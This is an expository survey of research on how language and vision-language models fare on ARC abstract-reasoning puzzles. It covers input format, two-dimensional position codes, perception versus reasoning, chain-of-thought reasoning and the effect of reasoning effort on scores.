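Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, tried to separate three possible causes of failure: difficulty combining simple operations, an unfamiliar input format, and writing answers from left to right. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, solved 19 of 100 ARC tasks. They then built 100 puzzles for each of six single operations. GPT-4o scored 98% on changing a colour and 96% on filling a closed shape, but 13% on moving a shape, 15% on copying one and 12% on mirroring.

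**Composition.** GPT-4o scored 2% on puzzles that combined moving and copying. It scored 13% and 15% on the two operations separately, so it would be expected to score about 2% on the combination if success on each were independent. This makes the result weaker evidence for Wu and colleagues' view that the model has limited ability to compose skills than their training experiment. After extra training on single operations, the small model Llama-3 improved from 39% to 98% on changing colours and from 1% to 78% on a scaling operation, but its score on real ARC tasks fell from 5% to 2%.

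**Input format.** GPT-4o could read the grids. It always gave their size correctly, and it was 91% accurate both at locating a shape's corners and at swapping rows and columns. But when the researchers described the grids in words, using coordinates, its score rose from 13% to 53% on moving, from 15% to 40% on copying and from 12% to 30% on mirroring. Its score on filling fell from 96% to 72%. So a model may answer questions about a grid correctly and still fail to use the same information when it looks for a rule. Coordinates seem to help when the rule is about position, perhaps because the model can then move a shape by adding a small number to its coordinates.

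The order in which GPT-4o has to write the cells affects how often it solves the mirroring puzzles here. The output in these puzzles contains the original pattern and its reflection side by side. When the reflection is on the right, the model writes the original cells of each row first and can then reverse what it has just written. When the reflection is on the left, it has to start with the reversed cells. GPT-4o solved 28% of the first kind and 13% of the second, a statistically significant difference. The prompt contains the original pattern in both cases, so the harder order doesn't hide any information. Writing order can't be the main cause of failure, because the model still got 72% wrong in the easier direction.

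### Reading in both directions

Most current language models are decoder-only, which means they process the prompt and the answer as one sequence in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When such a model processes the top row of a grid, it can't use the rows below. An encoder-decoder model has a separate encoder that lets every input token draw on all the others before the decoder starts writing. This should suit grids, where the meaning of a cell often depends on the cells below it.

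*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) compared small models of both kinds, trained on puzzles from generators, which are programs that produce endless variations on a rule. "Small" grids measured up to 15×15 and "large" ones more than 16×16.

| Exact answers | Decoder-only (Qwen3-1.7B) | Encoder-decoder (T5Gemma, about 2B) |
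|---|---|---|
| Trained on small grids, tested on small | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Trained on small grids, tested on large | 24.3% | 5.9% |
| Trained on large grids, tested on large | 65.0% | 33.9% |
| Trained on large grids, tested on small | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| One demonstration per puzzle | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Four demonstrations per puzzle | 51.9% | 23.4% |

The encoder-decoder model was ahead only when it had a single demonstration. Extra demonstrations, which ought to make a rule clearer, cut its score nearly in half. Nishat and colleagues suspect a problem with long inputs, and the model could take in only about 8,000 tokens, a quarter of what Qwen3 could. The two models also differed in earlier training and tokenisers, so we can't tell from the study which design is better for grids, but the results give reason to doubt that reading in both directions is enough by itself.

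Both models lost most of their accuracy when the grids went from small to large, even though the rules stayed the same. Bober-Irizar found the same pattern in o1-mini, but here the models had practised the rules. They had apparently learned something that depended on the size of the grid.

### Giving each cell two coordinates

Attention by itself does not depend on token order, so a transformer needs a position code, a set of numbers that marks where each token belongs. In a language model, the code normally follows the token's place in the sequence. Counting from zero, with one token per cell and one per line break, the cell in column 4, row 2 and the cell below it are at positions 46 and 67 in a 20-column grid, but at 26 and 37 in a 10-column grid. A two-dimensional code gives them the coordinates (4, 2) and (4, 3) in both grids.

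Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, measured the effect of this change. They used a vision transformer, which is a transformer built for images, and treated each cell as a token. They trained a separate small network for each of 400 ARC tasks, with about a million examples per task. The networks therefore didn't have to infer a rule from three demonstrations, and the experiment mostly tested whether they could represent the rule at all. With ordinary one-dimensional positions, the networks solved 18% of new examples.

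The first improved version marked the ends of rows and grids with special tokens, placed every grid on a canvas of fixed size and gave each cell a two-dimensional code:

sinusoid(*p*) = [ sin(*p* / 10000^(2*k*/*d*)), cos(*p* / 10000^(2*k*/*d*)) ] for *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

code(*x*, *y*) = [ sinusoid(*x*), sinusoid(*y*) ]

Here *d* is the length of the network's internal description of a token, and each value of *k* adds a wave of a different length. Like the hands of a clock, the waves together identify a number that no single one could. One half of the code is for *x* and the other is for *y*, so all cells in a column share the same *x* half, however wide the grid is. This version solved 66%.

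The networks still confused nearby cells of the same colour. Li and colleagues therefore added a second scheme, which adjusts how strongly cell *i* attends to cell *j*:

score(*i*, *j*) = (match between their contents) + *r* × (|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| + |*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*|)

The last part is the number of steps between the cells along rows and columns, and *r* sets a penalty for distance, with different values for cells earlier and later in reading order. The neighbour below is now one step away, like the neighbour to the right. The full system, ViTARC, solved 75%. It also learned how much weight to give position compared with colour, and it received a number for the object that each cell belonged to.

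The researchers then removed one part at a time and retrained the networks on a sample of 100 tasks, where the full system scored 78.8%. It scored 60.8% without the distance penalty, 73.0% without the learned weighting, and 75.4% without object numbers. On average, two-dimensional distance thus mattered much more than the object numbers. But the object numbers were decisive for a few tasks, and accuracy on one fell from 100% to 2% without them.

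ViTARC is good evidence that poor position codes can make a network fail even when it has plenty of examples of the rule. It is weaker evidence about large language models. These networks had about 2.8 million parameters, and their scores depended sharply on the amount of training. On ten tasks, the full system averaged under 1% with 500,000 examples and 73% with a million, so the plain version might also have improved with more training. Needing a million examples is also the opposite of what Chollet meant by intelligence, and Li and colleagues say that ViTARC does not solve ARC, which requires one system to handle new tasks. VARC, a later vision network, also treated the puzzles as images.

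### Should a general intelligence cope with an awkward format?

However, the digits contain the whole puzzle, and a person given them could colour in squares on graph paper. A system said to have general intelligence ought to be able to do something similar. Bober-Irizar raises this objection himself and considers it reasonable, though he also likes the comparison with asking people to reason in four dimensions.

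The reply is right about what to expect of a general system. A model that fails because it can't keep track of columns has still failed, and the cause makes no difference to someone who needs help with a spreadsheet. But the reply doesn't help explain why the model failed. GPT-4 solved only one of 50 vertical filling puzzles but 46 of the horizontal ones, so its low vertical score is very weak evidence about its ability to infer a filling rule.

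ARC Prize lists high scores for the leading models of 2026. Assuming these models received the grids as text, as is customary, a one-dimensional format can't be an insurmountable barrier. Wu and colleagues called left-to-right writing an "intrinsic limitation", which now looks too strong. The format made the puzzles harder, but better models overcame the difficulty. The scores don't show how. The models may have had more practice with grids, or they may have used their chain of thought to work out positions before writing the answer.

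Format was not the only difficulty. Scores fell sharply on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid but has more complex rules. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle in which coloured particles move from the back of a "spaceship" to its nose. Land's system made 29 attempts at it using text, images and program code, and all of them failed, so changing the format was not enough to solve that puzzle.

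The format problem is larger still in the games of ARC-AGI-3. If a 64×64 board is written with one token per cell and one per line break, each cell is 65 tokens away from the one below it, and every new frame takes 4,160 tokens. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that existing systems for these games still pass the board to the model as raw numbers, characters or an unlabelled picture, and leave the model to find the objects. The paper's subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning", summarizes its view of what limits these systems.

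## Separating seeing from reasoning

A solver can get a grid task wrong because it misread the grid. If it places a red cell in the wrong column, it will look for a rule that fits the wrong grid, even if its reasoning is sound. GPT-4V did far worse on very easy puzzles shown as images than GPT-4 did on the same puzzles given as text, so image input can cause additional errors. Perhaps vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, reason well enough about these puzzles and fail mainly because they misread the images.

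### Describing each image alone

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this hypothesis with a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, a vision-language model sees each image in the puzzle separately and describes its objects, shapes, positions and colours in ordinary language. In the second stage, a model receives the whole puzzle and the descriptions, works out the rule and answers. The researchers compared the results with the usual one-stage test, in which a model gets only the images.

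The first stage has to describe each image separately because a model that saw an input and its output together could give away the rule. In the mirror puzzle, it might write that the red shape "flips to face left", leaving the second stage little to infer. A model that sees only the input can write that three red cells run down the left edge, with a fourth to the right of the middle one. The second-stage model still has to compare this with the description of the output to discover the flip.

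The experiment used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler rules than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of drawings, only one of which shares a concept, and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which objects make a board light up and decides whether new combinations would light it, answering yes, no or undetermined by the evidence.

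| Puzzles (weaker model / stronger model) | Weaker model, one stage | Weaker model describes and reasons | Stronger model describes, weaker model reasons | Stronger model, one stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o / Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.05% | 20.13% | 32.89% | 34.22% |
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o / o1) | 8.05% | 20.13% | 31.54% | 52.03% |
| Bongard-LOGO (GPT-4o / o1) | 62% | 73% | 80% | 78% |
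| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5 / GPT-4o) | 22% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 93% |

Scores rose by 11 to 13 points even when the same model described the images and did the reasoning. Most of this improvement remained when the second-stage model received only the descriptions, scoring 70% on Bongard-LOGO and 32% on ACRE. The original gain was therefore probably not mainly due to the model having the images as well as the descriptions.

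The most striking result came from ACRE, where LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, went from 22% to 82.5% when GPT-4o described the scenes for it. That is not far below GPT-4o's own 93%. In the first version of their paper, released in December 2025, Wang and colleagues had tried a stronger describer only on ACRE. They added the other two datasets in the version for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and one of the new results fits the hypothesis less well. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o remained 20 points behind o1 even with o1's descriptions. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 had seen Mini-ARC in training, because it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 there but not on ARC itself. But o1 is a reasoning model, so it may also have been better at reasoning than GPT-4o.

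### Where the errors began

Wang and colleagues also read the models' responses to samples of 50 Mini-ARC, 100 Bongard-LOGO and 50 ACRE tasks. They divided each solution into four steps: reading the demonstrations, inferring the rule, reading the test input and applying the rule. They assigned every wrong answer to the earliest step that failed.

| Errors | Reading demonstrations | Inferring the rule | Reading test input | Applying the rule | Total |
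|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, one stage | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| Mini-ARC, two stages | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO, one stage | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 38 |
| Bongard-LOGO, two stages | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| ACRE, one stage | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 38 |
| ACRE, two stages, LLaVA-1.5 describes | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 32 |
| ACRE, two stages, GPT-4o describes | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the one-stage tests, 103 of the 120 errors began with a misreading. This supports the perception hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because these errors were counted only as misreadings, even if the model would have failed to find the rule anyway.

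The two-stage rows suggest that this happened fairly often. When a model worked from its own descriptions, misreadings across the three sets fell from 103 to 62, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. On Mini-ARC, the researchers recorded no misreading in 26 of the 50 two-stage attempts. GPT-4o solved only 13 of those 26, so it has a problem with reasoning as well as with reading the puzzles.

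### Doubts about the two-stage test

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were well behind the best systems by the time the paper came out, so we can't infer much from the results about the models of late 2026. ACRE questions also have three possible answers, so if the researchers scored each question separately, using its own descriptions only raised LLaVA-1.5 from below the level of guessing to roughly that level.

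The descriptions may also do some of the abstracting. The Mini-ARC prompt calls for objects and "any additional patterns", and states that the observations should help later models discover the rule. The model describes each image in isolation, so it can't compare them, but it still groups cells into objects, and that grouping is a good part of the solution to many grid tasks. GPT-4 benefited from the same kind of help when Xu and colleagues gave it lists of objects. Writing descriptions also gives a model more text to work with before it answers, which could help even if its vision were perfect.

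The Mini-ARC test may not have involved pictures. The prompt defines 0 as the background colour, and a sample description refers to cells with "value 3", so the model may have received the grids as digits. In that case, "perception" would include reading a grid from text. The sample description also wrongly puts two green cells in the top row instead of the second and swaps a yellow cell with a blue one. A second-stage model that relied on this description would be reasoning about the wrong grid, which may help explain why Mini-ARC scores stayed at 20%.

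Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sorting errors by hand is partly subjective, and that their conclusions apply only to this kind of puzzle and to the models they tested. The experiment is good evidence that these models often misread puzzles and that their scores understated their reasoning ability. The Mini-ARC results do not support the stronger claim that reasoning was only a secondary problem.

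### Easier puzzles, still shown as images

In *EasyARC*, Unsal and Akkus (2025) first showed vision-language models ordinary ARC tasks as images. The models scored close to zero, so the researchers wrote programs to generate much easier puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must draw a line through a marked cell, count the odd-coloured cells, copy a pattern, identify the colour of one side of the grid or replace one colour with another. Each type has three levels of difficulty. The models received the demonstrations as an image and the test grid as text.

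Of the five models tested, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 20%. It did best when the task was to identify which colour changed or which side set the output colour, and worst when the task was to count cells. Unsal and Akkus suggest that it had a "blurry" view that kept the general look of a grid but lost the details. That would explain why it could often work out that the answer should have the rarer colour, but not how many cells to draw.

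Not all of the mistakes came from misreading the picture. Models sometimes stated the correct rule for a diagonal line but then drew only the half above the marked cell, or put the line in the wrong place. QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model, spontaneously used something like the two-stage method, copying the picture into text and then reasoning from the text, but it still scored below 20%. Putting the puzzle into words is evidently not enough when the model perceives the picture poorly.

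### Newer models on picture puzzles

Tests from 2026 show that vision has improved a lot but still lags. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) collected 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles in the style of IQ tests, including sequences, rotated figures and odd-one-out questions. On the abstract puzzles, made of geometric shapes, 17 older or smaller models averaged 26.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 41.3% and 70.9%, all below people. GPT-5.6 did far better on ARC-AGI-2, so a model can be excellent at grid tasks and much less reliable with pictures. The comparison is loose, though, because the puzzles differ in more than their format.

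For 209 of the puzzles, which used pictures of real objects, the researchers asked each model to describe the picture and then solve the puzzle in the same response. Another model compared the description with a reference that people had checked. When the description was right, the strongest models still gave the wrong answer about 9–12% of the time. These look like reasoning errors, but some may be misreadings that the judging model missed, since its judgments differed from those of human markers on about 7% of descriptions. The 209 puzzles left out rotations and three-dimensional shapes, because the researchers could not put these into words without losing information or hinting at the answer. Seeing and reasoning may be hardest to separate in those puzzles.

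In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) tested still newer models. They showed each model one example of an invented animal and several animals that were not examples. The model had to work out whether shape, texture or pattern defined the animal, and then classify new pictures. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.904 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886 after the researchers told them which three properties to consider. Sixteen open models scored between 0.505 and 0.671, and only three of them beat a simple program that measured how similar the pictures were.

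The researchers also gave models a correct list of each animal's properties, so the models didn't need to see the pictures. Several models still struggled to find the defining property. Others did much better with the correct list than with properties they had read from the pictures. Perception is therefore the main obstacle for some models and reasoning for others. Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 can't show which is the main obstacle for vision-language models in general.

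*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes measuring both obstacles for a given model and test. It measures the share of the model's errors that better visual information would correct, and the share that a stronger reasoner would correct using only what the first model had seen. The same error can count towards both shares, which avoids the bias of assigning each error to its earliest failing step. Presentation also makes a large difference in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where a better briefing on the opening screens raised a model's perception score from 3 to 25 out of 28, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*.

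### Images for the rule, text for the cells

If pictures and text fail in different ways, a system might do better by using each where it works best. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, a single model solves each task in three steps:

1. It sees the demonstrations as coloured grids and writes the rule in words.
2. It receives the grids again as digits and applies the rule to the test input.
3. It sees its answer as a picture beside the demonstrations and judges whether the answer follows the same pattern. If not, it tries again, up to three rounds.

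The researchers varied the format of one step at a time, using the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and one attempt per task.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no separate rule | 8.25% | 35.0% | 42.25% |
| Rule from text, applied in text | 10.5% | 35.25% | 42.5% |
| Rule from images, applied in text | 13.5% | 38.75% | 45.5% |
| Rule from images, applied to images | 6.25% | 23.75% | 25.0% |
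| Rule from images, applied in text, checked as images | 14.5% | 42.25% | 46.75% |

Using images to apply the rule clearly hurt performance, lowering o4-mini's score by 20.5 points. Using images to find the rule raised scores by about 3 points, or 12 tasks out of 400, a gain small enough that chance could matter in a single run. But all three models improved by a similar amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In one example, GPT-4o decided from the digits that the rule was to pick the most frequent number, but when it was shown the picture, it correctly said to keep the large connected blocks.

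Checking the answer as an image also helped more than checking it as text. After three rounds, GPT-4o improved from 8.25% to 12.0% with images and to 8.75% with text. Stronger models gained less, and o4-mini reached 44.75% with images and 43.25% with text. The researchers attribute this to a model's tendency to repeat its mistake when it checks its work in the same format, while a picture can reveal a broken symmetry that was hard to notice in the digits.

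They also trained two small models, one to find rules from images and the other to apply them in text. The pair reached 13.25%, compared with 9.75% for a single text model trained on the same 200,000 tasks. Some of that advantage may come from having two specialised models instead of one.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, although one group helped models by turning pictures into words and the other by turning digits into pictures. Pictures make it easier to identify objects, and text makes it easier to state exactly where each cell is, so a model that has only one can gain from the other.

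### Text, image and code attempts at ARC-AGI-2

Land's system uses each format to attempt the whole puzzle, rather than giving each its own step. It makes up to 29 independent attempts with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5: 8 from text, 10 from images and 11 by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each reads all the attempts with their reasoning and proposes two answers, and a points system selects the final two.

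Land's system scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at about $39 per task, and 76.1% on the public tasks. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% on the semi-private tasks, at about $16 per task.

The formats often succeeded on different puzzles. Among the 130 public test inputs that received all 29 attempts, 2 were solved only from text, 6 only from images and 7 only with code. In one puzzle, the solver must enlarge a small region, like a magnifying glass. Seven of the ten image attempts solved it, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the code attempts. Another puzzle involves following the edges of shapes, and only code attempts solved it.

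Those counts don't show how much each format added to the final score, because the formats had different numbers of attempts and different mixes of models, and extra attempts alone would produce some unique successes. Land never ran the whole system with one format removed, because each full run cost about $2,400. The judges' contribution is easier to isolate. They solved seven more test inputs than a majority vote over the same attempts would have. In one case, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, and the judges picked the single attempt that was right.

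Two of Land's observations complicate the idea of perception as a separate first stage. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, possibly because exact pictures led the models to read the cells one at a time instead of looking at shapes. Land also tried a pipeline that identified the objects, then the transformation, and then solved the puzzle, but it made results worse because the first stage's omissions and errors carried over to the later ones. This result came from informal trials during development, so it is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' experiment. But it suggests that a fixed description can help a model with poor perception and hinder one that could otherwise re-examine the puzzle with a rule in mind.

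### Is a test without words fair to a language model?

If so many failures begin with seeing, ARC may not be a fair test of reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that ARC measures something narrower than abstraction and reasoning in general. In their view, noticing that a shape has rotated or grown is mostly perceptual abstraction. Science and mathematics, they say, depend more on conceptual abstraction, which deals with things a picture can't show, such as justice, entropy or a prime number, and which people handle largely through language.

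Arkoudas and Batzoglou also question the decision to exclude language. Nearly all people have language, so it is not specialised knowledge like chemistry. A five-year-old who groups coloured cells into objects draws on visual abilities that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Removing words to be fair to people could therefore make the test unfair to language models, much as a visual intelligence test is unfair to someone with impaired sight. They cite the findings of Wang and colleagues in support, and point out that Chollet himself recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, whereas the prior knowledge of people and transformers differs.

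The benchmark's designers left language out so that neither people nor machines could gain an advantage from having learned more. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's 2026 report, adds that every task is unique and that previously learned heuristics don't help with ARC-AGI-1. Mitchell and colleagues say that puzzles without language make it harder for a model to succeed by retrieving something similar from its training data.

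This answers the worry about memorisation well but the worry about fairness less well, because leaving out words removes an advantage that language models have and keeps one that people have. The claim that learned heuristics don't help is also doubtful. Arkoudas and Batzoglou observe that many of the best ARC systems write programs, which they can do because their models were trained on enormous amounts of Python.

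Their own benchmark, ProofGrid, gives some idea of how models reason without visual input. Models write short logical proofs in a simple notation, and a program checks them. On one of the easier tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs 94% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 35%, so models of that generation differed greatly in reasoning even without pictures or grids. ProofGrid and ARC also rank models differently. o4-mini was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid, yet it solved more ARC tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the text-only experiment above. Proofs require deduction, while grid tasks mostly require induction, so one test can't replace the other.

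Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that ARC tests some kind of reasoning, and the aphasia study by Kean and colleagues supports them on that point. The fairness objection matters mostly for low scores, because a model that solves the puzzles has also overcome the visual handicap.

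## From answering in one pass to reasoning at length

Even a solver that sees a grid perfectly may need several tries to find its rule. In the mirror puzzle, a solver that first tries the half turn has to notice that it fails and look for another rule. A language model that answers at once has almost no opportunity to do this.

### A fixed number of layers per token

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer processes the output of the one below it. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so it performs 80 rounds of computation in sequence before it picks a token, however hard the question is. A longer prompt adds no rounds, because the model processes all its tokens in parallel.

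A model that must answer the mirror puzzle immediately starts with the top left cell. The mirror rule puts a 0 there and the half turn puts a 4, so the model has to choose one before it writes anything. It runs its layers again for every later cell, but the tokens it writes have to be part of the answer, so it can't use them to note that a rule has failed.

A chain of thought lets the model make that note. It can write out the green shape after a half turn, with 0 3 3 as its top row, compare this with the actual top row, 0 0 3, and reject the half turn. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 80,000 layer steps in sequence instead of 80.

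According to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. Most theorists believe this class excludes problems whose steps must be done in order. Chains of thought remove this limit. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer can reproduce any logic circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* intermediate steps.

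Very short chains are not enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer stays in TC⁰ if its chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and that widening the network is no practical substitute for depth. But if a transformer repeats the same layers a number of times that grows logarithmically with the input length, it can work out whether a route leads from one point in a graph to another. Finding which cells of a grid belong to one connected object is an easier version of that problem. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* builds on the same idea with a model that adds steps by repeating layers instead of writing more text.

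These theorems don't show that a one-pass model must fail at any particular ARC puzzle, because they concern inputs of unlimited length and ARC grids stop at 30×30. A shallow circuit can easily flip a grid, for example. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

### Chollet's account: fetching procedures and combining them

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet explains the early failures by describing a language model as a store of millions of small procedures absorbed from human writing. The model retrieves the procedure that best fits the prompt and applies it to the input. Such a system can be extremely good at anything in its store, but on this account it has no way to combine several procedures into a new one when no stored procedure fits.

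His evidence was that language models had barely improved on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale, while programs that tried combinations of operations by brute force had reached up to 50%. This lack of progress is compatible with his account, but we would also expect it if the models kept misreading the grids. Wu and colleagues' more direct test of composition doesn't decide between these explanations either.

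o3 changed Chollet's assessment. He reads its chain of thought as a program in ordinary language, put together for the puzzle at hand, and suggests that o3 searches through many possible chains with another model judging which look promising. He compares this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores sequences of moves. He also says plainly that he is speculating about how o3 works.

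The published figures for the o3 preview allow a simpler explanation than guided search. The model scored 76% with 6 samples per puzzle and 88% with 1,024. It used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the first setting and 57 million in the second, or roughly 56,000 per sample in both. The extra computation therefore went into more attempts of about the same length. Independent chains of thought, with some method of choosing among their answers, would produce the same pattern. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the two settings cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5.

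Chollet also pointed out a weakness in programs written in ordinary language. A computer can't test a paragraph of English by running it on the demonstrations, as it can with a Python program. A model has to judge whether the paragraph works, and that judgment may be wrong on unfamiliar puzzles.

The o3 preview's score of 88% overstated the ability of the model that people could later use. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize measured it at 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium, which was still ten times GPT-4o's score. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored below 3% with either. At high effort it returned too few answers to score.

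### Training on answers that a program can check

Room to write is not enough by itself. Gendron and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models of its generation to write out their reasoning and found no overall gain. Those models could produce text that looked like reasoning, but their training had given them little practice in testing an idea and abandoning it. Developers of reasoning models supply that practice with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes attempts and learns from how well they turn out. A common version goes like this:

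1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, coding exercises with tests, or grid tasks.
2. The model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, ignoring the reasoning.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
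5. The cycle starts again with other problems and the adjusted model.

In its simplest form, the adjustment in step 4 is

change in weights ∝ sum over attempts of (reward − average reward) × ∇ log P(attempt)

where P(attempt) is the probability that the model gives to that chain and answer, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. If the model makes eight attempts at the mirror puzzle and two are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt then counts with a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. Suppose the two right attempts tried the half turn on the green shape before answering. Checking a rule against every demonstration then becomes slightly more common, even though nobody told the model to do it.

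Long chains of thought can develop in this way because checking and backtracking make a chain longer and tend to produce right answers. In December 2024 Chollet thought that o3 depended on chains of thought written or labelled by people. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which had learned to reason at length without such examples, by having its answers checked.

Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average. The pretrained model has to succeed sometimes so that training has successful attempts to reinforce, which is one reason to expect reasoning to depend on what a model already knows.

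### What longer reasoning adds to the score

xAI's Grok models provided an early comparison in 2025. ARC Prize lists Grok 3, answering without extended reasoning, at 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% on its low setting for almost the same cost, about one cent per puzzle. Both scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2. The two models differ in training and in how much they write, so a better test is to run one model at several levels of effort.

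ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives such results for an open model from July 2026:

| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

More reasoning effort raised the score of DeepSeek's model by 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-2, as we would expect if rules with several steps leave more to try out and revise. The top setting cost 2 cents per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and 4 cents on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, it beat the cheaper o3 preview run from 19 months earlier at less than a thousandth of the price. Even the low setting beat that run, so much of the model's score comes from something other than heavy spending on each puzzle.

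Extra reasoning does not always help. On a few public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the DeepSeek model succeeded at high effort and failed at max. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's technical report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), describes a task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, the version built for longer reasoning, used 138,000 on the same task. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as a model gets more time to think.

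The games of ARC-AGI-3 give the strangest results. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort in both harnesses, and the costs here are for the whole test:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
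| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, Astra did much better at max effort than at low, and max also cost the least, presumably because a model that reasons before it moves wastes fewer moves. With the adapter, effort made little difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

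That may be a less serious problem than it looks for the view that long reasoning was the missing piece, because a game gives the model many passes. The model acts, sees what happens and acts again, and the adapter preserves its earlier work. A long series of moves can therefore partly replace a chain of thought, since the model can try a rule, see it fail and try another. A static grid task offers no such feedback, so the model has to test and reject rules in its own text. This explanation doesn't account for Astra scoring lower with low effort than with none in the standard harness.

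### Reasoning and the limits of knowledge

By the end of 2025, Chollet no longer thought that models were unable to recombine what they knew. He and his colleagues instead argue that current AI reasoning is tied to knowledge coverage, meaning how well the training data covers the subject. They say AI can reliably automate a kind of task if the model knows enough about the field and the task gives feedback that a program can verify. Human reasoning, in their view, is not tied to knowledge in the same way.

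They also argue that this dependence has created a new form of overfitting. In the ordinary form, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, which a private test set reveals. In the new form, a model has learned so much about one type of puzzle that it does well even on private puzzles, because they resemble the public ones, but does badly on other types.

Chollet and colleagues conclude from a fragment of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that ARC data must have been well represented in the model's training. ARC Prize's prompt contained digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC's designers assigned to those digits. The researchers can't tell whether this happened by accident or on purpose, or how much it helped.

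The fragment shows little more than that the model is familiar with the format. ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, so a model trained on the web would probably learn the colour code whether or not its developers cared about ARC. The fact that 6 means magenta doesn't reveal the rule of an unseen puzzle, but familiarity with the tasks could still help a good deal. A model trained on hundreds of them can predict fairly well which kinds of rules the designers favour, which helps it choose what to try first when three demonstrations leave many possible rules.

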